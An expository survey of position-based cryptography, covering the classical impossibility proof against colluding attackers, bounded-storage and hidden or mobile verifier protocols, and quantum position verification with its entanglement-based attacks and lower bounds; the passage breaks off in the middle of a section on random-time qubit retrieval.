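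"Position Based Cryptography" calls its standard setting the Vanilla model. The verifiers are at fixed points, and the prover claims to be at a point P inside the triangle or pyramid the verifiers form. Messages travel at the speed of light, either in all directions or in a chosen one. The verifiers can coordinate over a secret channel before, during and after the check.

The attackers can be anywhere except at P. They know P and the verifiers' positions, they have their own hidden channel, and their devices may be clones. Helbing and Kuipers (2014) work through the proof again in a student report, *Position-Based Cryptography*, and state two conditions that the original leaves mostly implicit: everyone knows the protocol, and computation takes no time.

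A secure protocol must accept an honest prover at P and reject any group of attackers with no member at P, except with negligible probability. Theorem 1 reads: "There does not exist a protocol to achieve secure positioning in the Vanilla model." The theorem covers protocols with any number of messages, sent at any times and in any order.

### The proof

The proof is an attack that works against every protocol.

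1. Draw a sphere around P, small enough that no verifier is inside it or on it. (On a flat map, draw a circle.) Let a be the time a signal takes to travel from the sphere to its centre.
2. Draw a straight line from each verifier to P, and put an attacker where the line meets the sphere. Verifiers in the same direction from P share an attacker.
3. Each attacker listens only to the verifiers on its own line. It forwards every message to each of the other attackers, after holding it for a time 2a − dist, where dist is the travel time between the two attackers. It also holds a copy for itself for the full 2a.
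4. Each attacker runs the honest prover's program on the messages it has collected, with its clock set back by a. When the program produces a reply, the attacker sends it only to the verifiers on its own line.

The holding time in step 3 is never negative, because two points on a sphere are at most one diameter apart and a signal crosses the diameter in time 2a.

Suppose a verifier sends a message at time s, and a signal takes a time T to travel from that verifier to P. An honest prover would receive the message at s + T. The attacker on that line is closer to the verifier and receives it at s + T − a. Holding and forwarding together take exactly 2a, so every attacker has the message at

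s + T − a + 2a = s + T + a.

Every attacker receives each verifier's message with a delay of *a* relative to a device at P. The attackers therefore all see the same messages as that device would, in the same order and with the same gaps between them.

The replies make up for the delay. If the honest prover would reply at time u, each attacker replies at u + a. A reply from P would take a time T to reach the verifier, but the attacker's reply takes only T − a. It arrives at

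u + a + T − a = u + T,

exactly when the honest reply would.

Every verifier therefore receives the same messages at the same times in both cases, so if the verifiers accept an honest prover at P, they also accept the attackers.

Extra rounds make no difference, because the copies of the program stay synchronized for as long as the protocol runs. If the program makes random choices, two copies might choose differently and send the verifiers conflicting replies, so the attackers agree on the random numbers beforehand. *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* (Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2017) gives attackers such shared random numbers in its model.

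Measuring the direction of the reply would not expose the attack either. Each attacker is on the straight line from its verifier to P, so its signal arrives from the expected direction. The attacker can also lower its transmission power to match the signal strength expected from P.

### Two attackers on a line

Suppose two verifiers, V1 and V2, are 3,000 km apart, and the claimed point P is between them, 1,200 km from V1. Signals travel 300 km per millisecond, so if we measure positions by signal travel time from V1, V1 is at 0 ms, P is at 4 ms and V2 is at 10 ms.

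V1 sends a random number at time 0, and V2 sends one at time −2. Both numbers reach P at time 4. The prover has to combine them and immediately send the result to both verifiers. It is due at V1 at time 8 and at V2 at time 10.

A single cheater at 3 gets V1's number at time 3 but V2's only at time 5. Its reply reaches V1 at time 8, as it should, but reaches V2 at time 12, which is 2 milliseconds late.

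If one attacker is at 3 and another is at 5, then a is 1. They are 2 milliseconds apart, so 2a − dist is zero and they forward messages without holding them.

| Time (ms) | Honest prover at 4 | Attackers at 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | V2 sends its number | V2 sends its number |
| 0 | V1 sends its number | V1 sends its number |
| 3 | | Each attacker receives the number from the nearer verifier and forwards it |
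| 4 | Receives both numbers and replies | |
| 5 | | Both attackers have both numbers, and each replies to the nearer verifier |
| 8 | Reply reaches V1 | Reply reaches V1 |
| 10 | Reply reaches V2 | Reply reaches V2 |

At time 4, when the honest prover would reply, neither attacker has both numbers. They can still answer on time because each is a millisecond closer to its verifier than P is.

Attackers have to hold messages when they are not directly opposite each other. In the triangle with 10 km sides from the previous section, three attackers might be evenly spaced around the centre, each 1 km from it and 1.73 km from the other two. A message takes 5.8 microseconds to travel between two of them, but 2a is 6.7 microseconds, so each attacker waits 0.9 microseconds before forwarding.

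### Why harder computations do not help

The attackers in this proof only perform the computation that the protocol requires of the honest prover, which must be able to do it quickly. They therefore never face the kind of problem that most cryptography relies on, one that attackers cannot solve in a reasonable time.

Chandran and colleagues therefore prove the theorem both for parties with unlimited computing power and for attackers with realistic limits. Liu, Liu and Qian likewise stress in *Beating Classical Impossibility of Position Verification* (2021) that a few colluding attackers always succeed efficiently, since each one does only as much computing as an honest prover and forwards some messages. The proof of work suggested for Client Presence Verification would make every accomplice compute as much as an honest client, so the attack would take more computing but would still be possible.

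The result still stands. Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty write in *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (2026) that no purely classical protocol can resist colluding attackers unless something limits what they can store or retrieve. "Classical" means that the devices exchange and process ordinary data, which anyone can copy, instead of quantum states. Taken literally, the statement overlooks provers that hold a secret the attackers lack. Researchers working on the theorem usually set such provers aside because they study what position alone can prove.

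### How many attackers it takes

Adding verifiers does not help either, because the attackers can put a device on the line between each new verifier and the claimed position. They never need more devices than there are verifiers. Chandran and colleagues note that the theorem holds even if the number of attackers is limited, provided the limit can grow with the number of verifiers.

Brody and colleagues consider it unrealistic to rely on having more verifiers than any attacker has devices, because wireless devices are cheap and small.

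Čapkun and Hubaux's attack on verifiable multilateration places one clone near each verifier, but two clones are enough for any number of verifiers. Some line through the false position P has verifiers on both sides and none on it. A clone slightly to one side of P is closer than P to every verifier on that side, and a clone slightly to the other side is closer to all the rest. Each clone then delays its reply to each verifier on its side so that it appears to be as far away as P. In three dimensions, a plane through P replaces the line.

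In the 10 km triangle, suppose two clones are used to fake a position at (5, 5). A clone at (5, 4) is 6.40 km from each bottom verifier, while the faked position is 7.07 km away. A clone at (5, 6) is 2.66 km from the top verifier, while the faked position is 3.66 km away. Each clone can make up the difference by delaying its replies by a few microseconds.

Challenges that meet at P make the attack somewhat harder. Suppose P, the claimed point, is the centre of the triangle, and a clone 1 km below it tries to answer both bottom verifiers. The clone is closer to them than the centre is, but farther from the top verifier, whose challenge it now needs as well. That challenge arrives so late that the clone's replies miss their deadline by 1.9 microseconds. The attackers therefore need three devices, one for each verifier, instead of two.

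### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the attackers have everything the honest prover uses to compute its replies. In the Vanilla model this assumption always holds, since the prover has no secret and no special hardware. If the prover has a secret key, the attack still works once every attacker has a copy.

Chandran and colleagues note that one can "get around this problem of multiple cloned adversaries" if the verifiers first give all future provers "unclonable tamper-proof hardware" containing secret information. They do not pursue this approach, because they want position to be the only credential. Whether owners can extract the key from real chips is a separate question about hardware.

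The attackers also need a fast channel between them. In the proof, their messages travel at the speed of light. If the two attackers on the line used straight optical fibre, a message would take 3 milliseconds to cover the 600 km between them instead of 2. Their replies would arrive 1 millisecond late, at times 9 and 11. A verifier with a millisecond of timing slack would still accept them. The attackers can also reduce the delay by moving closer to P. At 30 km on either side of it, their replies would be only 0.1 milliseconds late.

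If the verifiers broadcast their signals, the attackers have to agree on their roles beforehand but don't need to communicate during the check. An attacker's distance from any verifier is at most the distance from that verifier to P plus the radius of the sphere, so a broadcast reaches each attacker directly by the time that attacker needs it. In the example, the signal from V1 passes the attacker at position 3 and reaches the second attacker, at position 5, at time 5, exactly when the second attacker has to reply. The attackers do need to forward messages to each other if the verifiers use narrow beams or, as on the Internet, send packets to a single address.

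The attackers' ability to send replies in one direction matters more. If they could only broadcast, V1 would receive the expected reply at time 8 and a second copy at time 10 from the attacker at position 5. An honest prover's reply would arrive only once, apart from reflections. Attackers using radio can avoid this problem with directional antennas, and it does not arise on the Internet.

The attackers must be able to position themselves on the lines between the verifiers and P. The proof places them at equal distances from P only to keep the arithmetic simple. If signals take time a₁ to reach P from one attacker and a₂ from another, they take at most a₁ + a₂ to travel between the two attackers. A holding time of a₁ + a₂ − dist, where dist is the travel time between the attackers, therefore works in the same way. Each attacker can be anywhere between its verifier and P, including right beside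 either one.

Helbing and Kuipers emphasise that the attackers must also know where the verifiers are to find the right lines. The attackers must compute at least as fast as the honest prover, and they can use any processing time the verifiers allow the prover.

*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, 2010) observes that the attack relies on attackers keeping a message while also forwarding it. Attackers with too little memory cannot keep everything they receive, and nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Researchers have looked for ways around the theorem using both limits, as well as hidden verifiers.

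### What a timed reply still proves

Under the theorem, signals still cannot travel faster than light, so each verifier's own measurement keeps some value. The following argument is derived from the distance formula, and Chandran and colleagues do not state it.

If a verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and receives a correct reply, some device able to work out the reply was within the distance bound. This holds even if relays carried the messages and any number of devices cooperated, because the challenge had to reach such a device and the reply had to return from it. Brody and colleagues similarly say the verifier can be sure that "a machine" within that distance sent the reply.

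To be able to answer, a device needs only what the timed step requires, which may be the registers for one session or the private key itself.

The conclusions that several verifiers can draw depend on how many devices can answer. Suppose V1 and V2 are 3,000 km apart and each runs a separate distance-bounding exchange. V1 receives its reply after 8 milliseconds and V2 after 12, so the bounds are 1,200 km and 1,800 km, which add up to the distance between the verifiers.

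If only one device can answer, it must be within 1,200 km of V1 and within 1,800 km of V2, and P is the only point that satisfies both conditions. Accomplices who lack the key cannot change this, because they can only relay or delay messages.

If two devices hold the key, the verifiers learn only that one device is within 1,200 km of V1 and that one, not necessarily the same one, is within 1,800 km of V2. The attackers at 3 and 5 meet both conditions, and neither is at P.

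Attackers who reply without delay can reveal that there are two of them. In the example, the bounds would then be 900 km and 1,500 km. These add up to only 2,400 km, which is less than the distance between the verifiers, so no single place satisfies both. The verifiers could infer that two devices hold the key, provided the measurements were too close together in time for one device to have moved between the two places. By waiting before they reply, the attackers make the bounds consistent with a single device, so consistent bounds are no evidence that only one device holds the key.

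Copies also weaken the claim that a device is outside a country. A fast reply to a verifier far from the border still proves that a device able to answer is outside, but the original device could be inside.

Kent (2010), in *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data*, describes a positioning scheme for the case in which only one device can answer. The device, called a tag, shares secret bits with four laboratories that are not all in one plane. No attacker can read these bits. Each laboratory has its own list of them, divided into pairs, and repeatedly asks the tag for one randomly chosen bit from the next pair. The tag returns it immediately.

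As in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, an attacker who asks the tag early risks getting the wrong bit, so each laboratory obtains a distance bound that it can attribute to the tag. With all four bounds, the laboratories can verify the tag's position if the tag is inside the pyramid they form. The exchange uses up the secret bits, so Kent adds quantum key distribution, which generates new shared keys with quantum signals, to keep the scheme running indefinitely.

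This does not contradict the theorem, because the attackers cannot copy the data stored in the tag. Kent argues that this assumption may be reasonable if the tag is as well protected as the laboratories, for example if they are all satellites. It is harder to defend for a small tag in a hostile place, where an attacker might look inside it.

A timed reply also proves something only about the moment the device gave it. Brody and colleagues warn that a position check alone does not guarantee that later messages come from the same place. An intermediary can let a device at P pass the check and then take over the conversation. To link later messages to the device that passed, the verifiers need a key that only that device holds.

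### A verifier inside the claimed region

In practice, the claim is often that a device is in a region, such as a data centre, rather than at an exact point. Kon and colleagues define an attacker model for this case, in which the attacker's devices can be anywhere outside a protected region. They suggest that this model suits rules on where data may be kept.

If every verifier is outside the region, keeping attackers out of it does not stop them from making a device appear at any point P inside. The straight line from each verifier to P enters the region somewhere, and an attacker can stand on that line just outside the region. The attackers can be at different distances from P, so this works for a region of any size or shape.

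This construction fails if a verifier is inside the region. If the boundary has no inward bends, the whole line from that verifier to P is inside the region, so it has no point where an attacker could stand. The original proof has the same limit, because the radius of its sphere must be less than the distance from P to the nearest verifier. If a verifier is close to P, an attacker must be even closer.

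The distance formula gives a more direct proof that works for a region of any shape. Let ρ be the distance from the inside verifier to the nearest point outside the region. Every device outside is at least ρ away, so none can return a correct reply in less than 2ρ/c, where c is the speed of light. If the verifier accepts only faster replies, any accepted reply means that some device able to answer is inside, however many attackers cooperate outside.

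In the example, suppose the protected region extends from 1,050 to 1,350 km from V1, and the operator adds a third verifier at 1,260 km. The honest device at P is 60 km from this verifier and can answer in 0.4 milliseconds. The nearest point outside the region is 90 km away, so a signal takes 0.6 milliseconds to go there and back. With a limit of 0.5 milliseconds, the verifier accepts the honest device and rejects any device outside the region. The attackers at 900 and 1,500 km would need 2.4 and 1.6 milliseconds.

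This verifier does not cover the whole region, because an honest device at the far end, 210 km away, would need 1.4 milliseconds for the round trip. A single verifier at the centre of a circular region can cover all of it except a small margin at the edge, which is lost to the device's processing time. An irregular region needs several verifiers, each with a time limit short enough to keep its disc inside the boundary. A device then has to satisfy only one of them.

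*Impersonation with the Echo Protocol* explains that the Echo protocol checks location claims using a radio challenge and a sound reply. The protocol does not require cryptography, so any device in the region can answer, whatever identity it claims. If a key is added, only devices that hold the key can answer.

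## Limiting the attackers' memory or hiding the verifiers

The attack used to prove the 2009 theorem works only if the attackers can keep a copy of each message while forwarding it and know where the verifiers are. After proving the theorem, Chandran and colleagues designed protocols in which the verifiers send more data than the attackers can store. Other researchers had already proposed hiding the verifiers or keeping them moving.

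### More data than anyone can store

The cryptographer Ueli Maurer introduced the bounded-storage model in 1992. In this model, somebody broadcasts a random string so long that attackers can store only part of the information in it. There can be any number of attackers, with unlimited computing power, and they can store any summary of the string. The only limit is on the total length of what they store. Whatever they forward to each other about the string counts towards that limit, because otherwise two attackers could keep the whole string by sending it back and forth.

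An honest prover needs little memory because it reads only a few bits of the string. A short random number, K, specifies which ones. K is new for each check and is not a secret that identifies the prover. Specifying one position in a string of a trillion bits takes 40 bits, so a K that specifies 128 positions is 5,120 bits long.

Attackers who don't yet have K must choose what to store without knowing which bits will be needed. If they store half the bits, they know the bit at a random position half the time and guess otherwise, so they are right with probability 3/4. Their chance of getting all 128 bits right is about 1 in 10^16.

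Attackers do better to store a compressed summary of the string than a selection of its bits. By a standard result in information theory, a summary half as long as the string can reproduce about 89% of it correctly, which raises the attackers' chance to about 1 in 3 million. If the verifiers name 256 positions, the chance falls to about 1 in 9 trillion.

### The protocol on a line

Chandran and colleagues begin with two verifiers and a claimed point P between them. In the earlier example, V1 is at 0 ms, P at 4 ms and V2 at 10 ms, measured by signal travel time.

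1. The verifiers agree on K over their secret channel.
2. V2 sends K at time −2, and V1 sends the long string X at time 0. Both reach P at time 4.
3. The prover reads the bits of X that K names and immediately sends them to V1.
4. V1 accepts if the bits are correct and arrive at time 8.

V1 doesn't have to store X either. It knows K in advance, so it can note the right bits as it sends them.

| Device | X arrives | K arrives | Earliest reply at V1 |
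|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prover at 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Attacker at 3 | 3 | 5 | 8, but only if it has kept X |
| Attacker at 5 | 5 | 3 | 10, which is too late |

The security proof is based on what attackers can know at time 4, when X and K meet at P. K has not yet passed P towards V1, so attackers on V1's side have chosen what to store from X without knowing K. Attackers on V2's side may already have K and can read the right bits as X passes, but X reaches them only after time 4. Anything they learn from it has to travel back past P, so it reaches V1 after time 8. A reply that arrives on time can therefore depend only on K and the partial record of X, from which attackers can produce the right bits with only negligible probability.

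### Four verifiers and a chain of keys

In three dimensions, V1 sends a short key K1, and the other three verifiers send long strings X1, X2 and X3. All four messages arrive at P at the same time. The prover uses K1 to extract a key K2 from X1, K2 to extract K3 from X2, and K3 to extract K4 from X3. It broadcasts K4, and every verifier checks the value and its arrival time. The protocol works for any P inside the pyramid that the verifiers form.

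In this version, the verifier that sends X2 doesn't know K2, which depends on another verifier's string. It therefore can't tell which bits of X2 to record and would have to store the whole string.

To avoid this, the verifiers choose all four keys in advance. The verifier that sends X1 also broadcasts a correction, which is the XOR of K2 and the value that the prover will extract from X1. The prover XORs the correction with the extracted value to get K2. The correction alone reveals nothing about K2, because the extracted value looks random to anyone who couldn't read the right bits of X1. The other two verifiers send corrections for K3 and K4 in the same way.

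Chandran and colleagues extend the method to give a device at P a secret key, so that the verifiers can recognise its later messages. This is harder than checking its position because an attacker outside the pyramid may be at another point where all the messages meet. The attacker's reply would be too late for a position check, but it could still compute the key and use it later. One of their protocols therefore uses five long strings and excludes parts of the pyramid. Another combines the position check with ordinary key exchange and works throughout the pyramid, but is secure only if the attackers' computing power is also limited.

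### What the storage limit requires in practice

For simplicity, Chandran and colleagues assume that devices read and compute instantly. The proof also treats X as passing each point all at once, but a real transmission takes time, which helps the attackers. The prover cannot store X, so K has to reach it by the time X begins to arrive. An attacker on V1's side receives K a little later and has to store only the part of X that has passed in the meantime. After that, it can pick out bits as they arrive, as the prover does.

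This delay is twice the signal travel time between the attacker and P. If V1 sends a terabit per second, the attacker at 3 has to store 2 milliseconds of data, or 250 megabytes. An attacker 1 km from P needs less than one megabyte of memory. To overflow a terabyte of memory at that distance, V1 would have to send more than a million terabits per second.

Chandran and colleagues suggest using several sources on different frequencies. They also compare the source to an explosion, whose noise people can measure but not store. Attackers could be limited by reading speed rather than memory, and Chandran and colleagues call the setting the bounded-retrieval model in the full version of their work. But attackers can divide the reading among many receivers, so the limit has to hold for all their equipment combined.

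Attackers might not need to read the data. An attacker 1 km from P needs to delay the signal by 6.7 microseconds, which 1.3 km of optical fibre can do. The model rules this out by assumption, as it does reflections, but a real system would have to prevent it.

The messages must also arrive at P together. If K gets there 1 microsecond before X, the two meet 150 m closer to V1, and a device anywhere between that point and P can pass. With four verifiers, X1 and X2 arrive at the same time, but the prover has to extract K2 from X1 before it knows which bits of X2 to read.

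### Attackers who combine several strings

Brody and colleagues point out that Chandran and colleagues' proof needs a further restriction. An attacker who receives several long strings at once may store information about each one separately, but may not compute anything from them jointly, such as their XOR. The protocol on a line doesn't need this restriction, because it has only one long string. The restriction is hard to justify, since a receiver that picks up two overlapping radio signals already records a mixture of them.

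To see how joint computation could help, suppose each verifier in the 10 km triangle sends a long string, and the strings meet at the centre after travelling 5.77 km. The prover's reply is due back at the verifiers after a round trip of 11.55 km. Brody and colleagues place one attacker at the midpoint of each side and another beside each verifier.

Each midpoint attacker receives two strings after 5 km, computes a short message from both, and broadcasts it. After 10 km, the attacker beside a verifier has the messages from the two nearest midpoints. It also receives the strings from the other two verifiers, so it can compute the third midpoint's message itself, with 1.55 km of travel time to spare. The attack succeeds if the three messages are enough to work out the prover's reply.

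Researchers in communication complexity study the same problem as a game. Each player has an input written on her forehead, so she can see everyone's input but her own. Every player sends one message to a referee, who sees none of the inputs and has to compute a function of all the inputs. A secure positioning protocol of this kind needs a function the referee can compute only if the messages are very long.

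Chandran and colleagues also want the prover to read only a few bits of each string. Players who can take turns speaking can then compute the function easily by reading out those few bits. The protocol therefore needs a function that is easy to compute when the players take turns but hard when each sends only one message. Finding one was a long-standing open problem when Brody and colleagues published their result in 2017. They also proved a partial converse: a function that is hard in a slightly different version of the game, in which one player is the referee, gives a secure positioning protocol.

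They used this converse to build two protocols without the restriction on joint computation. In the simpler protocol, one verifier sends a long string X and the others send short random numbers. The prover joins these numbers and hashes the result to find out which bits of X to return. An attacker who lacks even one of the numbers cannot tell which bits will be needed. The verifiers can choose the short numbers in advance, so they don't have to store X. However, the proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is.

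The other protocol doesn't use a hash function. Every verifier sends a long list of numbers. The prover multiplies the first numbers in all the lists together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adds up the products. It stores only a running total but has to read every number. The attackers need to read no faster than the honest prover, so limiting their reading speed cannot protect this protocol. The verifiers must either store their lists or generate them from short random seeds, and using seeds makes security depend on the attackers' computing power as well.

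The kind of information attackers can extract also matters when there is only one verifier. In *Secure Distance Bounding Verification using Physical-Channel Properties*, Ahmadi and Safavi-Naini (2013) check that a prover is nearby using the way signals fade into noise with distance, instead of timing. On its own, this cannot stop terrorist fraud, because an accomplice near the verifier can relay every message to the distant prover. They prevent the relay by sending more data than the accomplice can capture. This works for every combination of distance and capture rate they consider if the accomplice can only pick out individual bits, but only for some combinations if the accomplice can compute any short summary of the data.

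### Hidden verifiers

*Securing Localization With Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2006) proposed limiting what attackers know instead of what they can store. *Secure Location Verification with Hidden and Mobile Base Stations* (2008), by Čapkun, Rasmussen and colleagues, developed the idea further. A hidden verifier only listens, so it sends no signals that could reveal its location.

In one version, the device broadcasts its claimed position by radio and ultrasound at the same time. The radio signal arrives almost instantly, and the ultrasound follows at about 340 m per second. The hidden verifier converts the delay between the two signals into a distance and compares it with its own distance from the claimed position.

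A cheater can change the gap by sending the ultrasound earlier or later, but the right change depends on the verifier's location, so a cheater who doesn't know that location has to guess. Suppose the cheater is 200 m from P. To pass as a broadcast from P, the gap at a hidden verifier 300 m from P and 150 m from the cheater must be 0.44 seconds longer than an honest broadcast from the cheater's real position would produce. At a verifier 250 m from P and 300 m from the cheater, it must be 0.15 seconds shorter.

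However, attackers can find a hidden verifier if they learn whether each attempt passed. Helbing and Kuipers describe the search, which comes from Chandran and colleagues. An attacker inside the area claims its true position but sends the signals in only half of the directions in which the hidden verifier could be. The verifier is in that half if the attempt passes and in the other half if it fails. On a flat map, ten attempts narrow the direction to about a third of a degree, which is 3 m across at a distance of 500 m. A second attacker repeats the search from another place, and the verifier is where the two directions cross. A third attacker is needed if the first two are in line with the verifier. The attackers can then imitate a device at P as if the verifier had never been hidden.

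Helbing and Kuipers see problems with having the verifiers limit the number of attempts. If the limit is per device, the attackers can share the search among many devices. If it covers all devices together, the attackers can use it up and lock out honest users. Keeping the result secret would stop the search, but that is impossible when the check controls a door or a network connection, because the user sees whether access was granted.

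### Mobile verifiers

A mobile verifier sends a challenge from one place and receives the reply at another. It tells the prover how long to wait before answering, so that the verifier has time to move. Attackers who cannot predict the verifier's route don't know which line to stand on.

The attackers can instead form a ring around P to cover every direction. Each one sends its reply outwards in a wedge, delayed to make up for being closer to the verifier than P is. The timing is exact only for a verifier on the line from P through that attacker, but others in the wedge may still accept the reply because verifiers have to tolerate some measurement error.

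In Helbing and Kuipers' example, the verifier moves randomly within 500 m of P but never comes closer than 50 m, and tolerates an error of 2.5 m. Eleven attackers on a ring of radius 50 m are enough to keep the error within that tolerance. Small gaps remain between their wedges, so they fool a single mobile verifier about 91% of the time. Against 20 independent verifiers they still succeed about 15% of the time, and it takes 50 to bring this below 1%. Making the tolerance a hundred times stricter, at 2.5 cm, only increases the number of attackers needed roughly tenfold, to about 105.

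The attack fails if the verifier can come inside the ring, just as attackers outside a protected region cannot fool a verifier inside it.

Movement can also help when the cheater knows the verifiers' routes. In *Secure Location Verification*, Schäfer, Nogueira and colleagues have a device broadcast its claim twice while one verifier moves straight towards the claimed point and another moves straight away from it along a different line. Each verifier measures the time between the two broadcasts, so their clocks don't need to agree. A cheater elsewhere would have to shorten the interval to satisfy the approaching verifier or lengthen it to satisfy the departing one, and one pair of broadcasts cannot do both. In *Secure Location Verification with a Mobile Receiver*, Baker and Martinovic (2016) compare arrival times at one fixed receiver and one moving one.

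Schäfer and colleagues' proof covers a cheater at a single location. Two cooperating devices with directional antennas could each send to one verifier and match the interval that verifier expects.

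## Position verification with quantum signals

The bounded-storage model assumes that attackers have too little memory to keep every message they forward. Quantum mechanics seemed to restrict attackers more reliably, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state, however much memory it has. An attacker must either keep the state or pass it on.

According to Buhrman and colleagues, Kent first considered position verification with quantum signals in 2002, under the name quantum tagging. He and others applied for a patent on an insecure scheme in 2004. Robert Malaney later proposed other schemes, and Chandran and others published one with a security proof. The proof implicitly assumed that attackers share no entanglement. Attackers who share entanglement can break all these schemes.

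### Qubits, bases and entanglement

A single photon can carry a qubit in its polarisation, the direction in which its electric field vibrates. The sender encodes a bit in one of two bases. In the first, horizontal polarisation means 0 and vertical means 1. In the second, one diagonal direction means 0 and the other means 1.

A receiver who measures the photon in the sender's basis reads the bit correctly. A receiver who uses the other basis gets a random result and destroys the original state, so measuring again cannot recover the bit.

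Two qubits can also be entangled. If their holders each measure their qubit in the same basis, they get the same random bit, whichever of the two bases they choose and however far apart they are. They can't use this to send a message, because neither controls the result.

### One qubit and its basis

In the earlier example, V1 is at 0 ms, the claimed point P at 4 ms and V2 at 10 ms, measured by signal travel time. The simplest quantum protocol works as follows.

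1. The verifiers secretly agree on a random bit and a random basis.
2. V2 sends the name of the basis at time −2, and V1 sends the bit, encoded in a qubit, at time 0. Both messages reach P at time 4.
3. The prover measures the qubit in that basis and immediately sends the result to both verifiers.
4. The verifiers accept if the correct bit reaches V1 at time 8 and V2 at time 10.

Suppose there are attackers at positions 3 and 5. At time 3, the first has the qubit and the second has the basis, and both have to reply at time 5. If the second attacker forwards the basis, it reaches the first at time 5, who can then measure the qubit and answer V1 on time. But the result reaches the second attacker only at time 7, so the reply to V2 is 2 milliseconds late. If the first attacker forwards the qubit instead, the second can answer V2 on time, but the reply to V1 is late.

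Attackers without entanglement do best if the first one immediately measures the qubit in a basis halfway between the two possible bases and tells the other the result. This gives the correct bit with probability cos²(π/8), or about 85%, whichever basis was used. Buhrman and colleagues proved that such attackers cannot exceed about 89%, and May (2026), in *Entanglement cost in non-local quantum computation*, gives a proof that 85% is the maximum. Attackers who start each round without entanglement therefore have at most about a 1 in 7.5 million chance of passing all of 100 rounds.

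### Breaking the protocol by teleportation

Quantum teleportation transfers the state of a qubit using an entangled pair and two ordinary bits. The sender measures the qubit together with its half of the pair, which gives two random bits. The receiver's half then has the original state, possibly altered in one of a few simple ways. The receiver uses the two bits to undo any alteration. Until they arrive, the receiver's half looks random, so no information travels faster than light.

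At time 3, the first attacker teleports V1's qubit to the second attacker and sends the two classical bits from the teleportation measurement. The second attacker already knows the basis, so it measures its half of the entangled pair without waiting for the bits, then sends the first attacker the basis and the result.

The attack works because the alterations can flip the encoded bit but never change its basis. One of the two teleportation bits indicates whether a flip occurred in the first basis, and the other does the same for the second. At time 5, both attackers have the result, the basis and the teleportation bits, so both can give the correct answer on time. The attack always succeeds and uses one entangled pair per round.

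A protocol could require a more complicated operation, whose result the attackers could not correct so easily. But Buhrman and colleagues used a technique by Lev Vaidman to find an attack that works for every operation. The attackers teleport the state back and forth many times without waiting for each other's bits, until the chance that an alteration remains is as small as they like. They then exchange ordinary messages once, simultaneously, and each recovers its part of the answer. Therefore, no quantum protocol is secure against attackers with unlimited entanglement, however many rounds it has.

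The amount of entanglement this attack needs grows doubly exponentially with the number of qubits in the protocol. Beigi and König (2011), in *Simplified instantaneous non-local quantum computation with applications to position-based cryptography*, reduced the growth to exponential. In their version, the attackers share many entangled pairs, called ports. Teleportation makes the state appear almost unaltered at one of the receiver's ports, but only the sender learns which one. The receiver performs the required operation on every port without waiting to learn which one holds the state, and discards the others later.

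### The gap between the bounds

Attackers with no entanglement fail, but an exponential amount is enough to break any protocol. According to *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026), the central question is whether some protocol is secure against attackers with polynomial entanglement, an amount that grows only as a fixed power of the protocol's size.

The best proven lower bounds on the entanglement attackers need are far below the exponential amount used in the known attack. According to May, some operations on n qubits require the attackers to share an amount of entanglement at least proportional to n. Nobody has proved a faster-growing requirement without relying on a mathematical conjecture. *Lower bounds on non-local computation from controllable correlation* (2026) introduced two methods that give bounds for many more operations, but these bounds are also at most linear.

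In *Exponential lower bounds for low-degree strategies in position-based quantum cryptography* (2026), Moreno-Cuadrado, Palazuelos and Perez-Garcia proved an exponential lower bound on the resources needed for attacks in which the attackers' actions before they communicate depend on the required operation only in a mathematically simple way. This class includes attacks like Beigi and König's, so a general attack that uses far fewer resources would need a different approach. The bound would extend to all attacks if a conjecture about the geometry of certain abstract spaces is true.

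Attacks that need less entanglement already exist for many particular operations. For example, if the verifiers' strings determine where the prover must send a qubit, the entanglement needed is at most exponential in the memory a computer needs to work out the destination, so a rule that takes very little memory can be attacked with little entanglement.

### One qubit and two long strings

The protocol in *A single-qubit position verification protocol that is secure against multi-qubit attacks* (Bluhm, Christandl and Speelman, 2022) exploits the fact that entangled qubits are much harder to produce and store than ordinary bits. V1 sends one qubit and a string x of n ordinary bits, and V2 sends another n-bit string y. The prover works out the measurement basis from a public function f(x, y), measures the qubit and replies to both verifiers. Neither attacker knows the basis until it has received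 the other's string.

The function must not be too simple. Suppose each string is a single bit and the basis is x XOR y. The first attacker can switch the qubit to the other basis if x is 1, which leaves it in the basis given by y. The second attacker knows y, so the teleportation attack works with one pair, as before.

Bluhm and colleagues proved that, for a randomly chosen function of two n-bit strings, attackers who each hold fewer than about n/2 qubits fail each round with at least a fixed probability. The verifiers can repeat the test until such attackers almost always fail. An honest prover still handles only one qubit at a time, but it needs a table of the function's values, which has about a trillion entries for two 20-bit strings.

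May points out a weakness in how this proof counts resources. It treats every attacker action as a reversible quantum operation, but real attackers could measure some qubits partway through and use the results to choose their next step. To cover this case, the proof has to count their classical memory as qubits, so attackers might succeed with fewer actual qubits than the bound suggests.

If attackers have unlimited classical memory and communication and the equipment is noisy, the best proven lower bound on the entanglement they need grows only with the logarithm of n, the string length. *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of about half the logarithm of n, minus a constant. Even with strings of a million bits, this would guarantee security only against attackers with fewer than ten qubits. According to May, a better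 bound is difficult to prove because it would also improve the bounds for conditional disclosure of secrets, a problem in classical cryptography where researchers have long been unable to prove such bounds.

May therefore counts the attackers' quantum operations instead. The verifiers can use a function that multiplies each bit of x by the corresponding bit of y and returns whether the sum is odd or even. Attackers with q qubits who perform G two-qubit operations and M measurements before exchanging messages must satisfy

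(log₂ q + 1)(2G + M) ≥ n,

apart from a correction for noise and loss that does not grow with n. With 1,000-bit strings and eight qubits, they need at least 125 operations, while the honest prover makes one measurement. This proof allows for imperfect equipment and free classical computing.

Another approach is to choose the basis with a hash function. Dominique Unruh proved in 2014 that this is secure against attackers who compute the hash a polynomial number of times, even with unlimited entanglement, if the hash function behaves like a random one. May doubts that this result carries over to real functions. Some functions that no efficient program can distinguish from random ones probably take very little memory to compute, which would make them attackable with few resources. The proof doesn't cover such attacks because it assumes that attackers can use the function only as a black box.

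### Asking for the qubit at a random time

Behera and Goyal (2026), in *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification*, found a way to make attackers use up entanglement while the honest prover waits. The verifiers give the prover a qubit to store. At a random time, a randomly chosen verifier asks for it back, and the prover must return it immediately.

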